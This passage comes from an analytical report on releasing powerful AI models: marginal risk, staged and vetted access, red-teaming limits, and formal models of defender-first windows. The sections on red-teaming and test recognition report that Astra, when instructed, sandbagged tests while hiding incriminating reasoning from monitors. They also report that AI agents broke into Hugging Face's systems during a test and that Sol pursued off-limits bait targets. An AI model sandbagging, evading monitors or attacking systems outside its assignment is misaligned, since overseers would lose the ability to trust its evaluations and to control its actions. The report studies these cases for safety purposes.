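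The largest models still need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But other companies run open-weight models for customers at low prices, which lowers this barrier. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies can see which models people use and could agree to watch for abuse. An attacker who wants complete privacy has to obtain the hardware or rent it from a company that does not inspect what its customers run.

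### Small additions accumulate

If every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues make this objection to relying on marginal risk. Suppose each release adds a fraction *g* to the risk that exists just before it. After *n* releases,

total risk = starting risk × (1 + *g*)^*n*

If ten developers each release a model that raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If society could tolerate a rise of only 50%, the ninth release would cross that limit, but it would score the same as the first on a test of marginal risk because each adds 5%.

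The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody can measure a model's risk so precisely. But Wallace and colleagues accept that the point applies to their own work. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually raise the danger to a high level without any single large increase, and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reasonably reply that this calculation assumes every release adds something, when many open-weight models are no more capable, no cheaper and no easier to use than others already available. Ten models of equal ability do not give an attacker ten times the help. If Thinking Machines was right about Inkling, for example, releasing it added almost nothing to the total risk.

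Risk can also fall between releases as people repair software and improve their defences. In the example, defenders would have to reduce the risk by about 4.8% after each release to keep the total constant. If they managed only 3%, the total would still rise by about 20% over ten releases. Open-weight models can help because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems. But this argument depends on defenders keeping up, and comparing two models does not show whether they have.

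### Which baseline to use

To find out how much risk publishing a model's weights adds, a developer should compare publication with offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this comparison but caution against assuming that the hosted service would be perfectly safe. Its filters sometimes fail, and the comparison should account for that. OpenAI and Thinking Machines instead relied mostly on comparisons with other open-weight models. These help show whether a release gives attackers anything new, but the baseline rises with each release.

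Developers may also want to count models that rivals will probably publish soon. If an equally capable open-weight model is due next month, withholding a model will delay attackers by only about a month. This is a legitimate consideration, but a forecast is less certain than a list of models already available. Every developer could also use the same forecast to justify publishing first, an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected for research papers. A developer that relies on such a forecast should at least name the expected substitute, explain why it would be as useful to the attackers in question and say when it is likely to appear.

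A government has more reason than a single company to use a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a particular year or an absolute limit on what a freely available model may be able to do. It can influence many developers at once, so it bears more responsibility for the whole series of releases. Tse and colleagues recommend a version of this for developers too, with periodic reviews of whether the accumulated growth in capability should change the threshold for release. However, a fixed limit set in 2024 could block a model that adds nothing to what everyone can already download. A sensible assessment therefore uses both the marginal comparison, to judge what withholding this model would achieve, and the fixed one, to judge whether overall risk has grown.

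## How staged release and red-teaming work

A developer that can't yet tell how much risk a model would add doesn't have to choose between publishing the weights at once and keeping the model secret. It can give a few people access, see what they find and then decide whether to admit more. A complete plan for staged release has five parts:

- an order of stages, normally from the narrowest access to the widest
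- a group of people to admit at each stage
- the evidence the developer will gather during each stage
- a rule for moving on, meaning what the evidence must show before the next stage begins
- a rule for stopping, meaning what would make the developer pause or go back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as gradual release over a predetermined period, with the developer using the time between stages to study possible harms and watch for malicious users. A fixed timetable makes the developer wait, but the next stage can begin even if nobody has learned anything. Requiring evidence before each new stage avoids this problem but can leave a model at one stage indefinitely. Stages have no standard length, and substantial research on a system's social effects can take from several weeks to years.

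Some staged releases end with published weights, while others never go beyond hosted access. A developer that hosts every stage can reverse a step that turns out badly, so it can risk some mistakes and learn from them. Publication can't be reversed, so a developer that plans to publish the weights must use the earlier stages to find out what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

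Either plan fails if somebody takes the weights early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### GPT-2

The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the weights of four versions, from smallest to largest: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI could study a weaker model in public use before publishing a stronger one.

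*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four partner institutions did in those nine months. The partners received a larger model under a legal agreement, used one through a secure interface, or both. Under the agreement, they had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

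Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and asked people whether the results were credible. People found text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and text from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, roughly the same as real articles. But the researchers had picked the three or four most readable of every 20 outputs, which hid differences between the models. When they used an automatic process and tested more outputs, the largest model was generally better than the next largest, though the gap was smaller than the one between the two smaller models.

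The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The fine-tuned models quickly learned to reproduce each ideology, and an existing detector was much worse at identifying their text as artificial.

OpenAI also worked on detecting text written by its models. A simple program could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 74% for the largest model, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model's text. OpenAI published the detector along with that model, accepting that people could also use it to practise evading detection.

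OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

Meanwhile, outsiders were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The two students at Brown University published theirs in August, so a similar model was already public when OpenAI released its largest version. OpenAI mostly could not find out how far other groups had got, which made it hard to judge how much time each delay gained.

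GPT-2's staged release showed that a developer can use a delay to learn things that inform its next decision. It is much weaker evidence that the delay prevented harm. If GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, OpenAI would have seen little misuse under any schedule. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people still struggled to get consistently convincing messages from it without close supervision. The researchers also found it difficult to weigh risks against benefits before publication, and called for better frameworks for weighing the two. OpenAI released the model in stages and gathered evidence, but used its own judgement to decide when to move to the next stage.

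*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Such a board could bring in testers with a wider range of uses in mind, and it would reassure them that they wouldn't lose access for reporting something unflattering. GPT-2's partners had depended on OpenAI for both the model and permission to publish.

### Structured access

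Every stage of GPT-2's release put another file on the internet for anyone to copy. Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on who gains from published research, later argued for structured access, in which the developer keeps the model but lets people use it. The developer must limit what users can do with the model and prevent them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. The second task is nearly impossible once people can download the weights, so structured access usually means hosted access.

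Debates about publication had mostly treated a model as information that a developer either shares or withholds. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, which people can use without owning. For example, a hospital can use a hosted model to summarise its records without being able to retrain the model for another purpose.

The interface can allow only questions and answers, or it can offer the supervised access that thorough audits need. Its controls are imperfect. Solaiman and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper on access that criminals can steal the keys to a customer's account and use the interface to extract information about the model. Structured access gives a developer the means to control each stage, but it does not determine who should get access or when.

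### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines' 2026 proposal for releasing open-weight models safely combines structured access with a path that can end in published weights. The company reasons that defenders have to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. It therefore suggests widening access in the following steps, though it doesn't insist that every model go through all of them in this order.

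- **Early access for defenders.** Selected organisations use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview. This resembles the private warning that a software maker gets before a researcher publishes a flaw.

- **Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders.** These users train the model on their own data. The winners of a US government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Fine-tuning also lets a user do more harm than prompting alone would, but the provider can still monitor the work and revoke access.

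- **Access to the internals for vetted safety researchers.** They can study how the model fails and how capable it becomes after further training. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of trained refusals came from work of this sort on open-weight models. They found, for instance, that removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity can disable its refusals.

- **Monitored access for the public.** The provider watches how a much larger and less carefully chosen group tries to misuse the model while it can still respond.

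- **Published weights,** if the evidence supports publication.

Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough as defences improve, but the company does not promise that any model will reach the last stage. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because lessons from an old model may not help defenders against the next one.

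Monitored public access is probably a weaker guide to the final stage, publication of the weights, than earlier stages are to the ones that follow them. A criminal who expects the weights to be published in a few months has a good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors. Serious misuse could therefore follow publication even if there was little during hosted use.

Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should halt progress or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans a more detailed framework. Its release of Inkling offers little guidance on these questions, because the company based that decision mainly on whether the model would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. That comparison would not be available for a model at the frontier.

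### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's stages for security work are more developed but do not lead to published weights. Its Daybreak programme gives approved people and organisations access to hosted models with fewer restrictions, for work on systems they have permission to test. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers: Blue, for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, and Red, for work closer to an attack, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable.

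OpenAI measured how often the models available at each level complied with requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login system.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model in August 2026** | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol |
| **Filters on OpenAI's servers** | On | Removed for approved users | Reduced safeguards |
| **Trained refusals** | Yes | Yes | Reduced by further training |
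| **Advanced requests completed** | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. The Red tier was more permissive mostly because of training. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

Applicants have to verify their identity and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI monitors approved accounts. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes their accounts harder to take over.

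OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also includes a rule for stopping. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This was more cautious than waiting for proof of danger, and the announcement let outsiders see what had triggered the pause.

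Further tests confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and that it now judged them sufficient. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. A small group of testers got its advanced hacking skills first, with Daybreak Blue to follow, so the model was at an earlier stage of release for security work than for most other uses. OpenAI set the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

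OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as able to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Each could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

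A few approved Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber first, and OpenAI said all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. The planned expansion follows a timetable, as in the 2023 description of staged release, and does not depend on results from the first customers. Anthropic and Google run similar programmes for vetted defenders.

Vetting customers does not stop a model from going beyond its instructions, which matters when the model is good at breaking into computer systems. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside its assignment in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Failures fell from about one in 18 tests to about one in 1,400. There were no failures with the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use.

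Defenders are using the models in a related project to repair open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 possible flaws in 65 projects, 661 completed repairs and 458 repairs that maintainers had accepted. Some of the findings may be harmless, but checking and repairing flaws seems to take longer than finding them. A developer that ends a stage on a fixed date could easily end it before defenders have finished.

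### What a red-team result depends on

Much of the evidence for moving to another stage comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm or reveal a dangerous skill. The value of a result depends on who did the testing, what time and access they had, and what they compared the model with.

Different dangers require different testers. Besides the two organisations that tested Inkling for dangerous skills and deception, Thinking Machines used Scale AI to look for general misuse and Handshake AI to test how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. A computer security expert might have missed most of what Handshake was looking for. Thinking Machines did not report how much time any of the four organisations had for testing, so readers can't tell whether they were as rushed as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

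Test results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's software into a full attack. Sol did better when each model could take 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. A tester who stopped at 300 turns would have underrated the specialised model relative to Sol, and a patient attacker could let it run for longer.

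Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, while OpenAI compared Astra with a fixed threshold. Their results mean different things, because a model could pass either test and fail the other.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If a red team gets a model to build a working attack, it has shown that the model can do so, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not manage it with the time and tools they had. When it released GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation that the leading versions could find flaws and build pieces of attacks, but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. Better tools or more attempts might have changed that result.

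Simple probability shows how little a few failures can rule out. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten runs at its simulated company network. A model that would succeed on a quarter of runs has about a 6% chance of failing all ten (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). Testers are much more likely to miss rarer faults. If a prompt gets past a filter once in 1,000 tries on average, a tester who tries it 300 times has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes. A million tries by the public would produce about 1,000 successes.

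Real testers do better than this calculation suggests because they learn from each attempt, but attackers also learn, and there are more of them. This is the best reason to release a model in stages, since each new group tries things the previous one did not while the developer can still respond to what they find.

### Testing without safeguards

The public will use a hosted model with its safeguards on, so it makes sense to test the model both with and without them. If the developer may publish the weights, the results without safeguards matter most, as OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss showed.

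The figures from Daybreak show that refusals also hid much of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at hacking. Even without the filters, Sol gave advanced help only about 2% of the time when asked. A model built on Sol with further training gave it 95% of the time. The training also improved some skills, but it can't have created all of them, since Sol had done better than the specialised version on ExploitBench at 300 turns.

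The 95% measures only how often the model complied. A developer considering publication also needs to know how often the model's answers worked, so the developer has to test the altered model on real tasks too.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Apollo suspected of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

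Developers try to catch sandbagging by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this check has become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to do badly on tests and avoid detection, it succeeded. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiments don't show that it would sandbag on its own, but they do show that a model could be sandbagging even if monitors find nothing incriminating in its reasoning.

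This affects how to read one of OpenAI's most encouraging results. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, OpenAI built another test with very difficult tasks and tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards went for these targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. If Astra had recognised the targets as bait, its perfect score would be much less reassuring.

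Sol's result is also an example of late discovery. The model had been public since July, but OpenAI reported this tendency only in September, using a test it designed after the break-in. Evaluators of GPT-4o likewise found its excessive flattery after people had started using it.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The company built another version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

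### Do small improvements need stages?

Staged release may not be worth the trouble if each model is only slightly better than the last, because the public has already adapted to one that is nearly as good. It also adds little if the developer already draws out a model's dangerous skills in testing, leaves a margin for error and reliably blocks misuse, because there should be few surprises left to discover.

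The second part of this argument is sound, but few developers can meet its conditions, because tests miss problems and attackers still get past safeguards. Developers with poor tests would benefit most from a limited release, though they may also be the least likely to organise one.

A supporter of staged release can agree that a model needs no special treatment if it does little more than its predecessors and wider testing would not reveal some new weakness. But the developer has to show that the improvement is small, and recent improvements in hacking have been large. The UK institute saw a large jump in hacking ability in two closed models in April 2026. GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks on more than five times as many Linux flaws as researchers had managed in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then among the best models for this work.

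The size of the step also depends on the form of release. A new hosted model may be only slightly better than the hosted model it replaces. But if its developer publishes the weights, the step could be large for people who had only older open-weight models to run without supervision, because they could gain several months of progress in a day.

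## When delay does more good than immediate publication

Withholding a dangerous AI model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Some may be attackers, but others may be defenders who need the model. In July 2026, Commey published a mathematical comparison of release policies that accounts for who has to wait and for how long. It adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones, and ranks the policies by their totals.

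### Four policies and three groups

Commey imagines a developer that has already trained a model useful to both attackers and defenders. The developer has four options:

- **Controlled access.** The developer hosts the model or admits only approved users, and never publishes the weights.
- **A defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights on a date fixed in advance.
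- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately, with trained refusals or similar safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers act mainly because access is easy. Defenders are a large, scattered population of software maintainers, companies and public bodies.

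Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, which fits the evidence from tampering tests. The safeguards may still stop opportunists who don't bother to remove them. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative values, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13%. Removable safeguards are worth including if they prevent more harm than they cause by obstructing defensive work.

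### Who gets a substitute first

A substitute is another model that does the job in question well enough. Commey assumes that under restriction, substitutes arrive at random times, at a rate of *S* per year for sophisticated attackers and *D* per year for defenders, so the average waits are 1/*S* and 1/*D* years. In the baseline, *S* is 0.95 and *D* is 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders.

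To compare the two groups, Commey calculates how much of the future each one spends with the capability. With a discount rate of *r* per year, a group whose rate is *λ* has it for this share of the discounted future:

share = *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *r*)

The share rises with *λ*, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when *S* is greater than *D*. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, these attackers have the capability for 73% of the discounted future and defenders have it for 67%.

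This advantage alone doesn't make publication the better policy, because publication helps attackers too. Publishing the model at time *t* adds *q* × e^(−*λt*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−*λt*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. In the baseline, publishing after one year gives sophisticated attackers 39% of the model's usefulness to them and gives defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, defenders gain more.

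A model may be more useful to attackers than to defenders. In Commey's example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Publication then adds 0.68 units of capability to attackers after a year and 0.61 to defenders. Opportunistic attackers rarely pursue substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of anything the developer publishes. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after publishing it.

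The case for publication strengthens as *S* rises, because withholding the model achieves less. In a simplified version of the calculation, controlled access may be better below some value of *S* and publication better above it. One option may also be better at every value of *S*. Controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, and publication is better even when substitutes are slow to arrive if the ordinary benefits of open weights are large enough.

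### Where substitutes come from

An attacker can steal the weights, train a model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a reseller, download a rival's model or develop their own. If these routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose theft would take four years on average, training on another model's answers two years, and waiting for a rival's release one year. The combined rate *S* is then 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 per year, so the average wait is about seven months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen the wait to only eight months, because the other routes would remain open.

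Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says the three companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

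Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and resellers replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds the evidence that identifies them in its own records.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September against six Chinese companies, including Z.ai. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was common practice among developers everywhere, including American ones.

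It is less clear how well distilled models substitute for the originals. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

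Distillation mostly helps other AI developers, since training a model on another model's answers takes computing power and skill. Criminals benefit later if those developers publish the resulting models, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai often do. Distillation also requires access to a hosted model. Selling that access to the public makes distillation possible even if the weights are never published, while limiting access to a few vetted defenders largely prevents it. The rate *S* should therefore be lower during a defender-first window than under public hosting, but Commey uses the same rate for both.

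Theft is harder to measure because a successful thief has reason to hide it. Thieves may also take other information that would help a rival build a substitute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

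A rival's published model may also reach attackers before defenders. Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A state agency could start using its own copy almost at once, while a small hospital would have to trust a hosting company with its data or wait for a smaller version. If the weights were stolen instead of published, the hospital couldn't lawfully use them.

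### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window creates a head start only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *m* per year and the window lasts *t* years, the chance that a typical deployment finishes in time is

*m* ÷ (*m* + *S*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *S*)*t*))

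The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline sets *m* at 2.5 per year, an average deployment time of 4.8 months. For *S*, suppose attackers need 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, the midpoint of the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models at hacking. Then *S* is 12 ÷ 5.5, or about 2.18. A six-month window gives

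2.5 ÷ 4.68 × (1 − e^(−4.68 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.53 × 0.90 ≈ 48%

The table gives the chances for other windows, and for defenders who work twice as fast.

| Length of window | Average deployment takes 4.8 months | Average deployment takes 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 17% |
| Three months | 37% | 58% |
| Six months | 48% | 68% |
| No limit | 53% | 70% |

With the slower defenders, even an unlimited window can't do better than 53%, because attackers often find a substitute first. Defenders who work twice as fast do better than that in three months. A developer may therefore achieve more by paying engineers to write and install patches than by extending the window.

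These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *m*, and Commey warns that the gap between two models' release dates is different from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute. An attacker who steals weights could get them much sooner, while one who downloads a rival's model may still need hardware and skilled staff to use it.

The formula also assumes that each side's chance of finishing is the same every day, including the first. Real repairs go through several steps, so a very short window is probably less useful than the formula implies. If every deployment took exactly 4.8 months, a two-week window would never succeed and a six-month window would succeed 42% of the time. If attackers instead always found a substitute after exactly 5.5 months, a six-month window would succeed 68% of the time.

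A 48% chance of a head start is different from preventing 48% of the harm, because a late patch still stops later attacks and even an early one protects only the organisations that install it. Commey accounts for coverage separately. In the baseline, the defenders selected for a window have just under half the reach of all the defenders who could use published weights. Because a set date can pass without anyone being safer, Commey recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

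### Which policy comes out best

At the baseline values, the defender-first window scores highest, at −1.067, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and advises against treating the result as a recommended length.

Since the baseline values are guesses, Commey also compared the policies at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages describe only the combinations Commey chose to test, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best in the real world.

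The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ranges, almost as many as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Someone with different views about which inputs are plausible could reach a quite different conclusion from the same equations.

Commey's paper is mainly about how fast attackers find substitutes, but other inputs affected the ranking more. Controlled access ranked first in 25.3% of combinations when attackers' speed relative to defenders was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest. It ranked first in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as privacy, competition and local control, also had a larger effect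 than attackers' speed. Even a precise estimate of *S* would therefore not settle which policy is best.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Commey treats the two groups' searches for substitutes as independent, but a rival that publishes its weights may supply both groups on the same day. Commey also assumes that the developer always keeps its promise about when to publish, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. A real substitute may be good at finding flaws but bad at writing working attacks. The calculation leaves out leaks by the selected defenders and patches that don't work, both of which would make the window less valuable. It also leaves out substitutes that other defenders find during the window, and this omission makes the window look less valuable than it is.

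### The delay before disclosing a software flaw

Computer security faced an earlier version of this problem in deciding how long to wait before making a software flaw public. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how the length of the delay affects how quickly and how well the software's maker writes a patch. The best policy in their model was a deadline between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. In practice, 90 days became the normal deadline, sometimes with a 30-day extension.

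Commey's window has the same structure, but *m* is fixed, so the deadline doesn't affect how fast defenders work. If the threat of publication makes defenders work faster, a shorter window could do as well as a longer one. A window without an end date might even slow them down.

AI also makes the comparison less reassuring. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for the traditional delay in disclosing a software flaw to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the software's maker must patch it before anybody else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out how to exploit the flaw. AI makes each condition harder to meet. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack, and now need hours.

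### Release as a game

Landolt and colleagues model release mathematically as a game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The developer moves first by choosing how long defenders have the model before attackers can use it. Defenders and attackers then race in weekly rounds to patch or exploit each flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the patch once it ships.

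Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's weekly chance of completing each step with Claude Opus 4.6 and with its successor in the game, Claude Mythos Preview. With Mythos Preview, for example, a defender has a 31% chance of writing a patch in a given week, and an attacker has a 26% chance of writing an attack. The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance. The average times below are for a single flaw, and they add up the steps and allow a week to ship the patch. They leave out attacks that work backwards from a patch.

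| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has a working attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides makes both faster but increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to about three. Giving it only to defenders puts defenders 1.5 weeks ahead. In the full game, attacks become more frequent when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but defenders' overall losses barely change. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly at all from an improvement that both sides share.

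The best defender-first window calculated for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws in the game and 12 weeks with only one. In trials that varied the estimated chances at random for four successive pairs of models, some defender-first window was the developer's best choice 80% to 95% of the time for each pair.

This is a stronger endorsement of delay than Commey's, partly because attackers in this game can't find a substitute and stay one generation behind until the developer gives them access. If they took 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, as in the worked example, they would have a 63% chance of finding one within the 24 weeks.

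The numbers are also rough. The weekly chances came from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and estimated them from published test results. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value at which the length of the window made a difference. They present the game as a guide to the order in which people should get access, and don't claim to know the right number of days.

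Neither calculation explains why rivals publish the models that attackers use as substitutes. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) study a winner-take-all race in which developers choose how open to be while they are still developing their models. They looked for equilibria, which are sets of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. Beyond trivial cases, determining whether one exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *S* depends partly on how rivals respond to a developer's decision to delay, so past release dates may be a poor guide.

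### What a release decision must estimate

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need to make a real decision, none of which anyone has measured. The table lists them with the closest available evidence.

| Quantity | Nearest evidence | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute | The lag of open-weight models at hacking | It compares release dates and leaves out theft and preparation time |
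| How long defenders need to get a substitute they can lawfully use, and its cost | Hardware requirements and prices for open-weight models | Defenders differ greatly in money and skill |
| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | An average of about 63 days to fix flaws in the software industry | The average says little about the slowest organisations |
| How many attackers act only because public access is easy, and how much harm they do | Misuse of open-weight image models | Hacking and weapons require different skills |
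| How much extra protection broad access produces, and whether attack or protection costs more | Counts of repairs by selected defenders | Nobody has compared them with what the public would have repaired |
| How often a provider's safeguards block defensive work, and how quickly defenders can get an exception without exposing confidential data | OpenAI's tests of how often its models comply with advanced requests | The tests don't count blocked defenders or the time they lost |

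A developer can measure the third quantity during the window by recording when each partner got access, when it had a tested patch and when its users had installed it. A government could collect the same records from several developers. The fourth quantity is much harder to measure before publication, because people who act only when access is easy leave little evidence until then. It also has a large effect on Commey's ranking, so a developer should probably give a range for it and check whether the preferred policy changes within that range.

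### Software flaws and biological threats

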